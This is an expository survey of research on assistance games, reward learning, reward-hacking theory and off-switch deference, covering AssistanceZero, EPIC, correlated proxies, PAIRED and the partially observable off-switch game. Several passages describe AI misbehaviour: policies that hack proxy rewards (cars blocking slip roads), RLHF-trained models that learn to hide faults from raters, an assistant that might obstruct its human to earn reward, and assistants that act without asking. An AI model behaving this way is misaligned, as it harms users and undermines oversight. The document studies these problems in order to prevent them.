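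Other recent work has moved to goals that a program can check. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents in many video games, gives a Minecraft agent 100 points if the target item appears in its inventory and 0 otherwise. *MineEvolve* (2026) tests agents on 70 tasks from Minecraft's technology tree, from wooden tools to diamonds and armour. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they bring back the kind of objective that BASALT was designed to avoid.

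### The judge and the human player

BASALT starts from the same idea as assistance games. Its organisers, citing inverse reward design, argue that a machine should treat a reward function as evidence of what somebody wants, not as a definitive statement of it. But BASALT gives people a different role from the human in an assistance game, who acts alongside the machine and can respond to what it does. Some people demonstrated the task before training, and others judged videos of the agent after it had finished. People could also give live feedback during training, but the trained agent then had to complete each episode without human help.

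The methods that learned from comparisons did keep one part of the theory, the human model. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rewards of two videos, they assume that a person prefers the first with probability

exp(β*R*₁) / (exp(β*R*₁) + exp(β*R*₂))

The off-switch game also uses this model of a noisily rational human, but here the human chooses between two videos instead of between an action and a switch. The organisers suggested the same formula to entrants who wanted to simulate a judge while testing their programs.

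These methods dropped the belief about the person's preferences. An assistance-game machine gives a probability to every θ it considers possible, whereas a reward model of this kind is a single best guess. Suppose judges prefer one waterfall to another in 3 comparisons out of 4. With β set to 1, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The difference is the same if they prefer it in 300 comparisons out of 400, though a machine that kept a probability for each θ would be far more certain after 400 comparisons than after 4. In the off-switch game, uncertainty gave the machine a reason to wait for a person, and a machine that treats its best guess as the truth loses that reason.

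The agents that learned only by imitation did not represent the goal. Their networks output probabilities for actions, and the 2021 KAIROS classifier output probabilities for what was in the picture, but neither described what the person might want. Obsidian's agent came closest to acting cautiously. It could end an episode only when its probability of doing so passed a hand-set threshold, because otherwise it tended to stop too early. This rule would work the same way however unclear the task was.

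The original proposal gives an example where this difference matters. Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A good human assistant would point this out before buying anything. Shah and colleagues suggest training the machine to ask for clarification whenever a person in its place would. A machine trained this way asks because people asked in similar situations, so it may not ask in situations its training data didn't cover. A machine in an assistance game would ask because it was unsure what Alice wanted, provided its belief about her wishes was sound. None of the four BASALT tasks could distinguish between these two kinds of machine, because an agent had nobody to ask. A later Minecraft experiment put a person and an assistant in the same world, with a building to finish, and only the person knew what it should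 look like.

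## Deep reinforcement learning applied to assistance games, 2020 to 2026

In a Minecraft experiment published in 2025, Berkeley researchers used deep RL to train a machine for a full assistance game. In the game, the person can see a building that the machine cannot. The experiment builds on *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a theoretical comparison by Rohin Shah and nine co-authors, including Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. The paper considers what a machine gains by learning a person's preferences while it helps her instead of beforehand.

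### Asking and acting in one plan

*Reward learning* has two phases. First, one part of the system interacts with the person and estimates her reward function, possibly as a probability distribution. Then another part treats that estimate as final and acts to maximise the expected reward. *Assistance* has only one phase. The person remains part of the environment, and asking her a question is an action like any other.

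Shah explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. Suppose it is four o'clock, Alice gets home at six, and the three fillings are equally likely. Making the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another. The right pie earns 9 points and a wrong one earns none. The score drops by 2 points for each hour Alice waits after six and by 1 point for each question the robot asks her.

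| Plan | Pie ready | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake at once | 6 pm | 9 × ⅓ = 3 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start baking | 8 pm | 9 − 4 − 1 = 4 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice at six, then fill it | 7 pm | 9 − 2 − 1 = 6 |

A two-phase system can follow only the first two plans. Repeating its phases every few minutes wouldn't help, because it would still plan each time as if no more information will arrive. It would continue past the crust and finish a pie with a guessed filling by six. The assistance robot can plan around an answer it doesn't have yet, so it makes the crust, which all three pies need, and leaves the filling until it can ask.

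The same reasoning determines which questions the robot should ask. A system whose only task is to learn the reward function might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed, because it would learn something about her preferences from either answer. If knowing her hiding place would be worth 1,000 points in an invasion, and the chance of an invasion is one in a million, the answer is worth 0.001 points, far less than the 1 point the robot loses by asking. If the robot learned from the news that the chance had risen to one in a hundred, the answer would be worth 10 points and the robot should ask.

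An assistance robot can also learn without asking. If it sees Alice collecting flour and butter while loading the dishwasher, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learner could watch her bake one pie and help with the next, but it couldn't use what it saw to help with the first.

The paper shows that assistance is equivalent to reward learning if all communication has to happen in a first phase. The best assistance policy is therefore at least as good as the best two-phase policy, because an assistant can always do its learning first. But this comparison only covers optimal agents. Shah said that the paper is about whether optimal behaviour is what people want, not how to obtain it.

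One of its results made the problem easier to approach with deep RL. If the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving an ordinary POMDP in which the human is part of the environment, as the victim was in the adversarial-policy experiments. The assistant then only has to respond well to how the human actually behaves, and the two no longer have to agree on a joint plan.

### A building game with a hidden blueprint

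Deep RL had already succeeded on small problems of this kind. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained an assistant to collect objects of a shape that only its partner knew. The assistant moved along with its partner until the partner did something that revealed the shape, then collected objects on its own. It also raised the scores of human partners. But most training runs became unstable when the agents had to work from pixels.

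In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger problem, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, in which a person and an assistant build a house together but only the person can see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The players can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person builds.

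The hidden preference θ is the finished house. The reward is the drop in *edit distance*, the minimum number of placed and broken blocks that would turn the current structure into the planned one. A correct block therefore earns both players 1 point and a wrong one costs them 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed, but the text gives these values.)

Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals, counted as arrangements of blocks, at over 10⁴⁰⁰, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant practised on only a minute fraction of these, because its goals came from a dataset of houses that people had built in an earlier study. The researchers tested it on houses they had kept out of training.

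### Why ordinary policy training failed

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used deep RL algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but as an assistant that couldn't see the plan, it learned to do almost nothing.

The reward helps explain why. If a block has probability *p* of being right, placing it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. Early in training, the assistant doesn't know what the house looks like, so nearly every block it places loses points, and the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop building. The rewards are also noisy, because they include points from the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the plan will sometimes be wrong.

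Laidlaw and colleagues tested 21 combinations of changes to PPO. The best combination added a training signal for placing correct blocks and rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. With these changes, the assistant built 7.2 percent of the house. With the worst combination, it set the building back by 14.4 percent. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

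### Predicting the goal and searching ahead

Their alternative, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, as KataGo does. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither the reward nor what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

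- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- for each cell of the grid, a probability for each block type in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

The program then uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and spends more time on the promising ones. In each simulation, it chooses the assistant action *a* with the highest value of

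*Q*(*h*, *a*) + *c* × π(*a* | *h*) × √*N*(*h*) / (1 + *N*(*h*, *a*))

Here *h* is the history so far, *Q* is the average result of *a* in earlier simulations, π is the network's probability for *a*, and the *N*s count how often the search has visited *h* and tried *a*. The constant *c* controls how readily the search tries actions it has rarely tried before. The program draws a human action from the fourth output and computes the next state from the game's rules. It calculates the expected reward from the third output and continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet examined, where it uses the second output to estimate the remaining reward.

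Suppose the person has laid two corners of a stone wall, and the network gives a probability of 0.8 that the cell between them should be stone. Placing stone there is worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 points on average. If the network's best guess about a roof block has a probability of only 0.35, placing that block is worth −0.3, so the assistant should place the stone but not the roof block. Now suppose the assistant builds the wall one block too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks. The network can then raise its probability that the rest of that row should be air, which makes breaking those blocks worthwhile too. When working with real people, the trained assistant did break the remaining extra blocks after a correction like this.

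During training, the simulator knows the finished house, so the network can be trained on the right answer for every cell, while PPO has to learn from a single noisy reward at each step. But when Laidlaw and colleagues added goal prediction to their best version of PPO, the share of the house it built fell from 7.2 to 2.8 percent, perhaps because PPO had no planner that could use the predictions. Without memory of the game's history, AssistanceZero contributed nothing, as one would expect when the evidence about θ lies in that history.

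The table shows results over 1,000 test games with a clone of human builders.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

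The last row rules out extra computation during the test as the reason AssistanceZero won. Search mattered in training, where it gave the network better actions to imitate, but the trained network did not need it during the test.

### Choosing a model of the person

The clone in those tests was one of eight human models the team compared. Two learned by deep RL to build a visible house as well as they could. Three were behaviour-cloning networks trained on recordings of five people. These people played 18 games in all, nine of them with an experienced player as their assistant. The other three models used *piKL*, a method that searches for rewarding actions but favours those to which a cloned network assigns a high probability.

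| Builder, playing alone | Prediction error on human actions | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The error is *cross entropy*, which is larger when the model gave a low probability to what people did. The reward-seeking models built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The clone predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small mistakes led it into situations missing from the recordings. PiKL came close on both measures, but its building speed is weaker evidence because the researchers chose a setting partly to match people's speed.

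They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Assistants trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. This agrees with the 2019 Overcooked experiment, where agents designed for an efficient partner did badly with a more human one.

### Tests against imitation and with people

For the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with the piKL model and built two other assistants by imitating the usual stages of language model training. The "pretrained" assistant learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan and, like an autocomplete tool, acted only when it was confident. They trained the "fine-tuned" assistant further on the recordings of the human assistant and tried 540 combinations of settings to find its best version.

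| Assistant, playing with the piKL model | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. Nobody told them which assistant was which. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05 in a one-sided test).

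The difference between the two trained assistants is large enough to be convincing even with 16 people. The comparison with human help is less certain. The paper calls AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one caption but describes a sizeable gap in the main text, and the second description fits the ratings better. The expert was also a single person, Micah Carroll, the first author of the 2019 Overcooked study.

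### What remains of the 2016 theory

| | CIRL theorems | AssistanceZero |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Expected shared reward, with θ hidden from the machine | The same |
| Human's policy | Half of an optimal joint plan | A fixed model based on 18 recorded games |
| Prior over θ | Correct, and known to both players | Houses drawn from a dataset |
| Belief about θ | Exact, by Bayes' rule | A network's prediction for each cell |
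| Machine's policy | Optimal | Approximate, with no known bound on the error |

The cell-by-cell belief leaves out correlations between cells. If a wall is equally likely to be all oak or all stone, the network can give each cell a probability of one half for each material, but its output would be the same if each block's material were independent of the others. This does not affect the calculation of the next reward, which is a sum over cells. For plans that depend on several cells at once, the search has to rely on the network to revise its predictions after each simulated action.

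The machine is uncertain about which house the person wants, but the form of the reward is fixed, with one point for every correct block and nothing for anything else. This model cannot represent a person who changes her mind halfway through, or who would rather build the roof herself.

The game has no off switch, so the closest the assistant comes to deference is leaving blocks unplaced when it is unsure and undoing its work after a correction. It does this because it maximises expected reward under its predictions, as in the theory, but nobody has shown that those predictions stay reliable for an unfamiliar kind of building. The result without search adds to this concern, because the finished policy works well without using the explicit belief about θ, and training constrains the network's behaviour only in situations like those it was trained on. The network may have learned to act cautiously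 because it is uncertain, or only to imitate caution in familiar cases.

The experiment also keeps CIRL's assumption that the person knows exactly what she wants, which few real tasks satisfy. The participants saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint. In *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a former CHAI intern recalls finding this assumption very strange in 2017, because people often have to try something, such as durian, before they know whether they like it. The intern's project studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning her own preferences.

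### The argument against human feedback

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that human raters prefer. Their main objection to RLHF is that a rater can reward only what she notices. She may rate a program with a hidden bug as highly as one with no bugs, so training can favour hiding faults over fixing them. They also argue that raters usually compare single responses, which discourages a model from asking a question now to give a better answer later.

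In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wanted, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them. The researchers sketch how this could work for a language model. One model would play a user with a task from a large collection, the assistant would talk with this simulated user, and another model that knows the task would judge the outcome. For programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user, to give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

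The Minecraft study doesn't test this argument because it has no RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that standard RLHF doesn't fit a game with a second player, and that a rater could hardly judge a single action such as moving left instead of up. They add that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. But their fine-tuned assistant learned to assist from only nine recorded games, while AssistanceZero practised at length in a simulator that had access to every plan. Some of AssistanceZero's advantage may come from this practice rather than from the assistance game.

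The proposed remedy for deception also depends on that simulator. The assistant gained nothing by fooling the builder because the program scored each block against the true plan. A language model acting as judge would have no such access to what a real user wants, and an assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the rater's. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that there would be less incentive to deceive, which is reasonable if the judge has more information than the simulated user. Hidden tests cover only what somebody thought to test, a long-standing problem with any written objective.

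Learning from feedback doesn't have to produce a two-phase system either. On TalkRL, Shah distinguished between how people train a machine and how it behaves after training, and said that feedback could train a machine to act as an assistant. If raters judged whole conversations, they could reward a well-timed question. This would address the objection to judging single responses, but not the problem of faults that raters can't see.

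### Helping without inferring a goal

In *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", Du, Tiomkin, Abbeel, Dragan and colleagues took a rival approach. They trained machines to increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much her actions can influence what happens, rather than to infer her hidden goal. In a world without chance events, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations she can bring about within a given number of steps.

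In their example, a person faces four closed doors. A robot that tries to infer her goal may wrongly conclude that she wants door B, perhaps because its human model is wrong. An empowering robot opens B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C. She can then go where she likes, even though the robot never learns her goal.

The researchers tested the method in a small grid world and a lunar-landing game, and ran a user study. They acknowledge that it can't do better than a machine that knows the goal. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues made the method practical in larger problems by training a network to represent which future states a person's actions tend to lead to. They prove that these representations estimate a quantity similar to empowerment, and report that their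 method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and extended successfully to Overcooked.

Empowerment needs no list of goals, so no prior can wrongly exclude the right one. But it ignores useful evidence about what the person wants. In the building game, an empowering assistant might clear rubble or bring blocks within reach, but it would have no reason to prefer a stone wall to an oak one after watching the person lay 20 stones. People also sometimes want fewer options, as when a parent asks a robot to lock the medicine cupboard.

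### A proof for a simpler game

By 2026, Russell was also working on provably optimal learning algorithms for assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that AssistanceZero performs well in practice, but that nobody had found a way of learning to play assistance games that was proven optimal. The paper studies a game that repeats for *T* rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both learn the reward they have earned.

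Even this game has about 30.5 billion joint policies when there are 10 preferences and each player has 5 actions. The researchers avoid listing them all by using a property called *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. They treat the assistant's policy as a set of signals, each pairing a human action with a response. The human picks the best signal for her current preference, so adding a signal never hurts, but it helps less when she already has many. Efficient algorithms can find good, though not perfect, solutions to problems of this form.

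They measure success by *assistance regret*:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the paper proves that regret grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair would have earned. If the players start with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, regret grows no faster than about √*T*. Halving the bound on the average shortfall then takes about 4 times as many rounds, rather than 16 times. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can achieve a fraction above 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

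The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, but the human has to follow a particular one. She computes a good joint plan from her past preferences, plays her half, and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Real people don't do this, so the proof has the same problem as the joint plans of 2016. The game also leaves out much of what made Minecraft hard, because each round is independent, with no half-built house to continue, and the assistant always finds out how well it did.

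Preferences can change from round to round, which the original CIRL game did not allow. But the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the danger Russell noted in the first version of the model, that a machine could change what people want.

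## What can still be proved about trained agents

The 2026 proof about learning in assistance games covers two players who follow known algorithms. Most trained agents are neural networks whose workings nobody can describe so exactly. CHAI researchers have still proved several theorems meant for such agents, usually by using a quantity that engineers might measure to bound how badly an agent can perform. The simpler alternative to proof is to run the agent many times and count its failures.

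### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose the hospital cart makes 300 independent test trips without a failure. If it fails on a proportion *p* of trips, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.99 percent. The engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. At the same confidence level, *n* trips without a failure put the rate below about 3/*n*, so the engineers would need about 3 million such trips to show that the cart fails less than once in a million.

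The trips must be independent. If the 300 trips consist of 30 situations repeated 10 times each, and the cart behaves the same way each time a situation repeats, the engineers have just 30 independent trials and can only conclude that the rate is below about 10 percent.

The figure also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the test. Suppose the cart always fails when a mirrored trolley stands beside the lift, which happens on 1 trip in 1,000. It would have a 74 percent chance of passing the 300-trip test, and the engineers would be right that its failure rate is below 1 percent. But a prankster who discovers the fault can keep a mirrored trolley beside the lift, and the cart will then fail on every trip. KataGo's adversary similarly steered games towards ring-shaped groups that seldom arise in normal play. Testing against one attacker doesn't help much either, because 300 failed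 attacks bound only that attacker's success rate.

### Comparing rewards instead of behaviour

An agent that learns a reward function from people can pass a behavioural test even when the function is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. If the agent ranks A first but wrongly learns that C is better than B, it will still go to A, and the test won't detect the error. If A is later blocked, the agent will go to C, the user's last choice.

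They therefore proposed comparing the learned reward directly with the true one, without training a policy. Two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing, for example. Nor does paying the cart a point for each metre it moves towards the ward and taking a point back for each metre it moves away, provided that the payments follow a formula known as *potential shaping*. Their measure, *EPIC*, first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes any shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution:

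EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The main theorem bounds the *regret*, which here means the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

regret ≤ 16 × *K* × ‖*R*‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

‖*R*‖ measures the typical size of the true reward, and γ is the discount factor. *K* measures how poorly the coverage distribution represents what the two policies do. If either policy makes a move 10 times as often as that move appears in the distribution, *K* is at least 10.

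The bound holds even if the environment's rules change after the comparison, which no behavioural test can guarantee. But it is loose. Suppose every true reward is either 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. Then no policy can lose more than 200 points. With *K* equal to 10, the bound is 16,000 times the distance, so it is informative only if the distance is below 0.0125, which requires a correlation above 0.9996. In the paper's maze experiment, a reward learned by regression had a distance of 0.026 to 0.036, depending on the coverage distribution. Policies trained on it did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, as the small EPIC distance suggested, though the theorem could not have guaranteed this.

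The distance measure could also mislead. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using moves from random exploration, which seldom reached the spot, and got 0.017. That put Mirage closer to the true reward than either of the learned rewards that worked. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored about −30 in the maze, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward. When they used a mix of random and expert moves instead, the distance rose to 0.397.

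Mirage is consistent with the theorem because a policy that seeks out the spot makes moves that random exploration almost never makes, so *K* and the bound are both enormous. But an engineer can't calculate *K* without knowing where the optimal policies lead, and EPIC was supposed to let her compare rewards without finding those policies. A uniform coverage distribution gives a safe value of *K*, but with 1,000 states and 5 actions it could be as high as 5 million. The theorem also assumes optimal policies, which deep RL may not find, and a true reward to compare with, which researchers rarely have outside benchmarks.

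*STARC* (2023) objects that the bound limits absolute regret, when designers need to know the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. A loss of 1 point is trivial if that difference is 1,000 points, but total if it is 1. The paper proves that EPIC gives no bound on this relative loss.

### A proxy that works near familiar behaviour

Designers who can't write down the true reward often use a proxy instead. In a traffic simulation, they might want shorter journeys for everyone but reward a few self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained heavily to maximize average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

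Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this pattern into a definition and a theorem. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

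true improvement ≥ (1 / *r*) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

The improvements are averages per step, measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. It is 0 if each combination of situation and action is as common under one policy as under the other, and it grows very quickly when the new policy spends time on combinations that almost never occur under the base policy. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that does something the base policy never does.

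Suppose *r* is 0.8. If the new policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the policy raises the proxy by 1 but differs more from the old policy, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, and the new policy may be worse than the one it replaced. The proxy improvement can never exceed √χ². With a weak proxy, where *r* is 0.3, it has to reach 95 percent of that maximum before the theorem guarantees any gain in true reward.

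The theorem suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Language model developers already use a related penalty, but it compares the probabilities of individual actions rather than those of the situations that result. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by the action-based measure, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that nearly every penalty based only on actions fails to provide a general lower limit on true improvement.

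The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual action penalty | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
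| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five environments, though in the pandemic simulation it recovered little of the possible gain. But the theorem's guarantee does not cover any of these networks. Nobody can calculate χ² exactly for a network in a large environment, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate it, and its estimates can be wrong. They also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. An engineer who has only the proxy can't do that or measure *r*.

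### Training in environments that an adversary chooses

An adversary can also take part in training by choosing the environments the agent trains in. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) asked how a program should fill in the details of a training environment that its designers left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Randomly placed walls seldom form a maze worth solving, and an adversary trained only to make the agent fail will wall off the goal.

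Their method, PAIRED, trains one network, the adversary, to build mazes and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, to solve them. For each maze, the adversary and the antagonist receive the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist receives the negative of that difference. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze because both agents fail, so it does best by building mazes that only the antagonist can solve. GOAT later used regret in a similar way to choose partners in Overcooked.

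Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if the three networks are in equilibrium and if the adversary and the antagonist cannot gain even by changing their policies together.

Suppose there is an easy maze and a hard one, and both agents can solve only the easy one. The adversary always builds the easy maze. If the adversary alone switches to the hard maze, both agents fail and it still scores 0. If the antagonist alone learns to solve the hard maze, it gains nothing, because the adversary never builds it. This is an equilibrium with a measured regret of 0, but the protagonist would fail in the hard maze, which another agent could solve. The theorem excludes this case only through the second condition, since the adversary and the antagonist could gain by switching together.

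Training guarantees neither condition, and the researchers acknowledge that networks learning together may never converge. By a second theorem, a policy with the smallest worst-case regret will succeed wherever success is possible, if some single policy can do so and every success is worth clearly more than any failure. The PAIRED agents solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a harder maze in 18 percent. Agents trained against a purely hostile adversary managed 10 percent and 0 percent, and agents trained on random walls solved neither. If the theorems' conditions had held, and the adversary could have built these mazes, the PAIRED agents should have succeeded in every trial.

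### Predicting whether training will succeed

The bounds for EPIC and PAIRED both assume that somebody has found the best policy, so it matters how often deep RL finds it. According to the standard worst-case theory, if a task offers a choice of 3 actions at each of 20 steps, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward, an agent may have to try most of the 3.5 billion sequences. Yet deep RL often solves much longer tasks while exploring more or less at random.

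In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for the reason in 155 environments taken from Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds. They listed every state of each environment, sometimes tens of millions, to compute the best policy exactly. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would lead to the highest average score if it played at random from then on. PPO, the algorithm that later failed in the Minecraft building game, found the best policy in 80 of the 104 environments where this rule was optimal and in only 15 of the 51 where it wasn't.

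Some tasks require the agent to plan a few steps before it assumes random play. The researchers analysed a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of *k* actions, follows each with *m* random playthroughs, keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With *A* actions and *T* steps, it needs

*T*² × *A*ᴴ timesteps, where *H* = *k* + log_A *m*

The *effective horizon* is the smallest *H* for which this works at least half the time. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has 3 actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The formula gives about 180 million timesteps, while the worst-case figure is about 10²⁵. PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

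In the environments that each algorithm solved, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of training PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed. Across all 155 environments, the formula was 86 percent accurate at predicting whether each algorithm would solve them. That is less impressive for DQN than for PPO, because DQN solved 75 percent of the environments, so always predicting success would have been 75 percent accurate.

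Those environments contained no chance events. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to environments that randomly repeat some of the agent's actions. They had to assume that a neural network predicts accurately in new situations of the same kind as those in its training data. Their algorithm did as well as PPO and DQN in 85 percent of the environments that both had solved, and never succeeded where both had failed.

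This is good evidence that the theory identifies something real about deep RL, but it doesn't guarantee how a particular agent will perform. The theorems cover the researchers' own algorithms, and the link to PPO and DQN is a measured correlation. Engineers usually can't calculate the effective horizon of a new task, because that requires a complete list of its states. Success here also means finding the best policy for the stated reward in the training environment, so the theory doesn't cover distribution shift or mistakes in the reward.

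### Deference when each side knows something

In the original off-switch game, the human knows the value of the proposed action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation.

In one example, an assistant helps someone delete files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is compatible with just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what both players receive if the code runs, and they receive 0 if it does not.

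| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. The user can't see the code, so on version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 and refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 and agrees. The average over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The legacy code yields 3 or −1. When the assistant asks, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, as before, which yields 0 or 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. The best assistant therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though it shares her goals completely and she makes no errors.

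If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly in all four cases, and always asking would yield an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell her everything it has observed, or if she already knows everything relevant that it knows. If the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer.

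Between these extremes, remedies that look sensible can make the assistant defer to the user less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks before running code when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send slightly richer messages can also reduce how often it defers, if the messages still can't express everything it knows.

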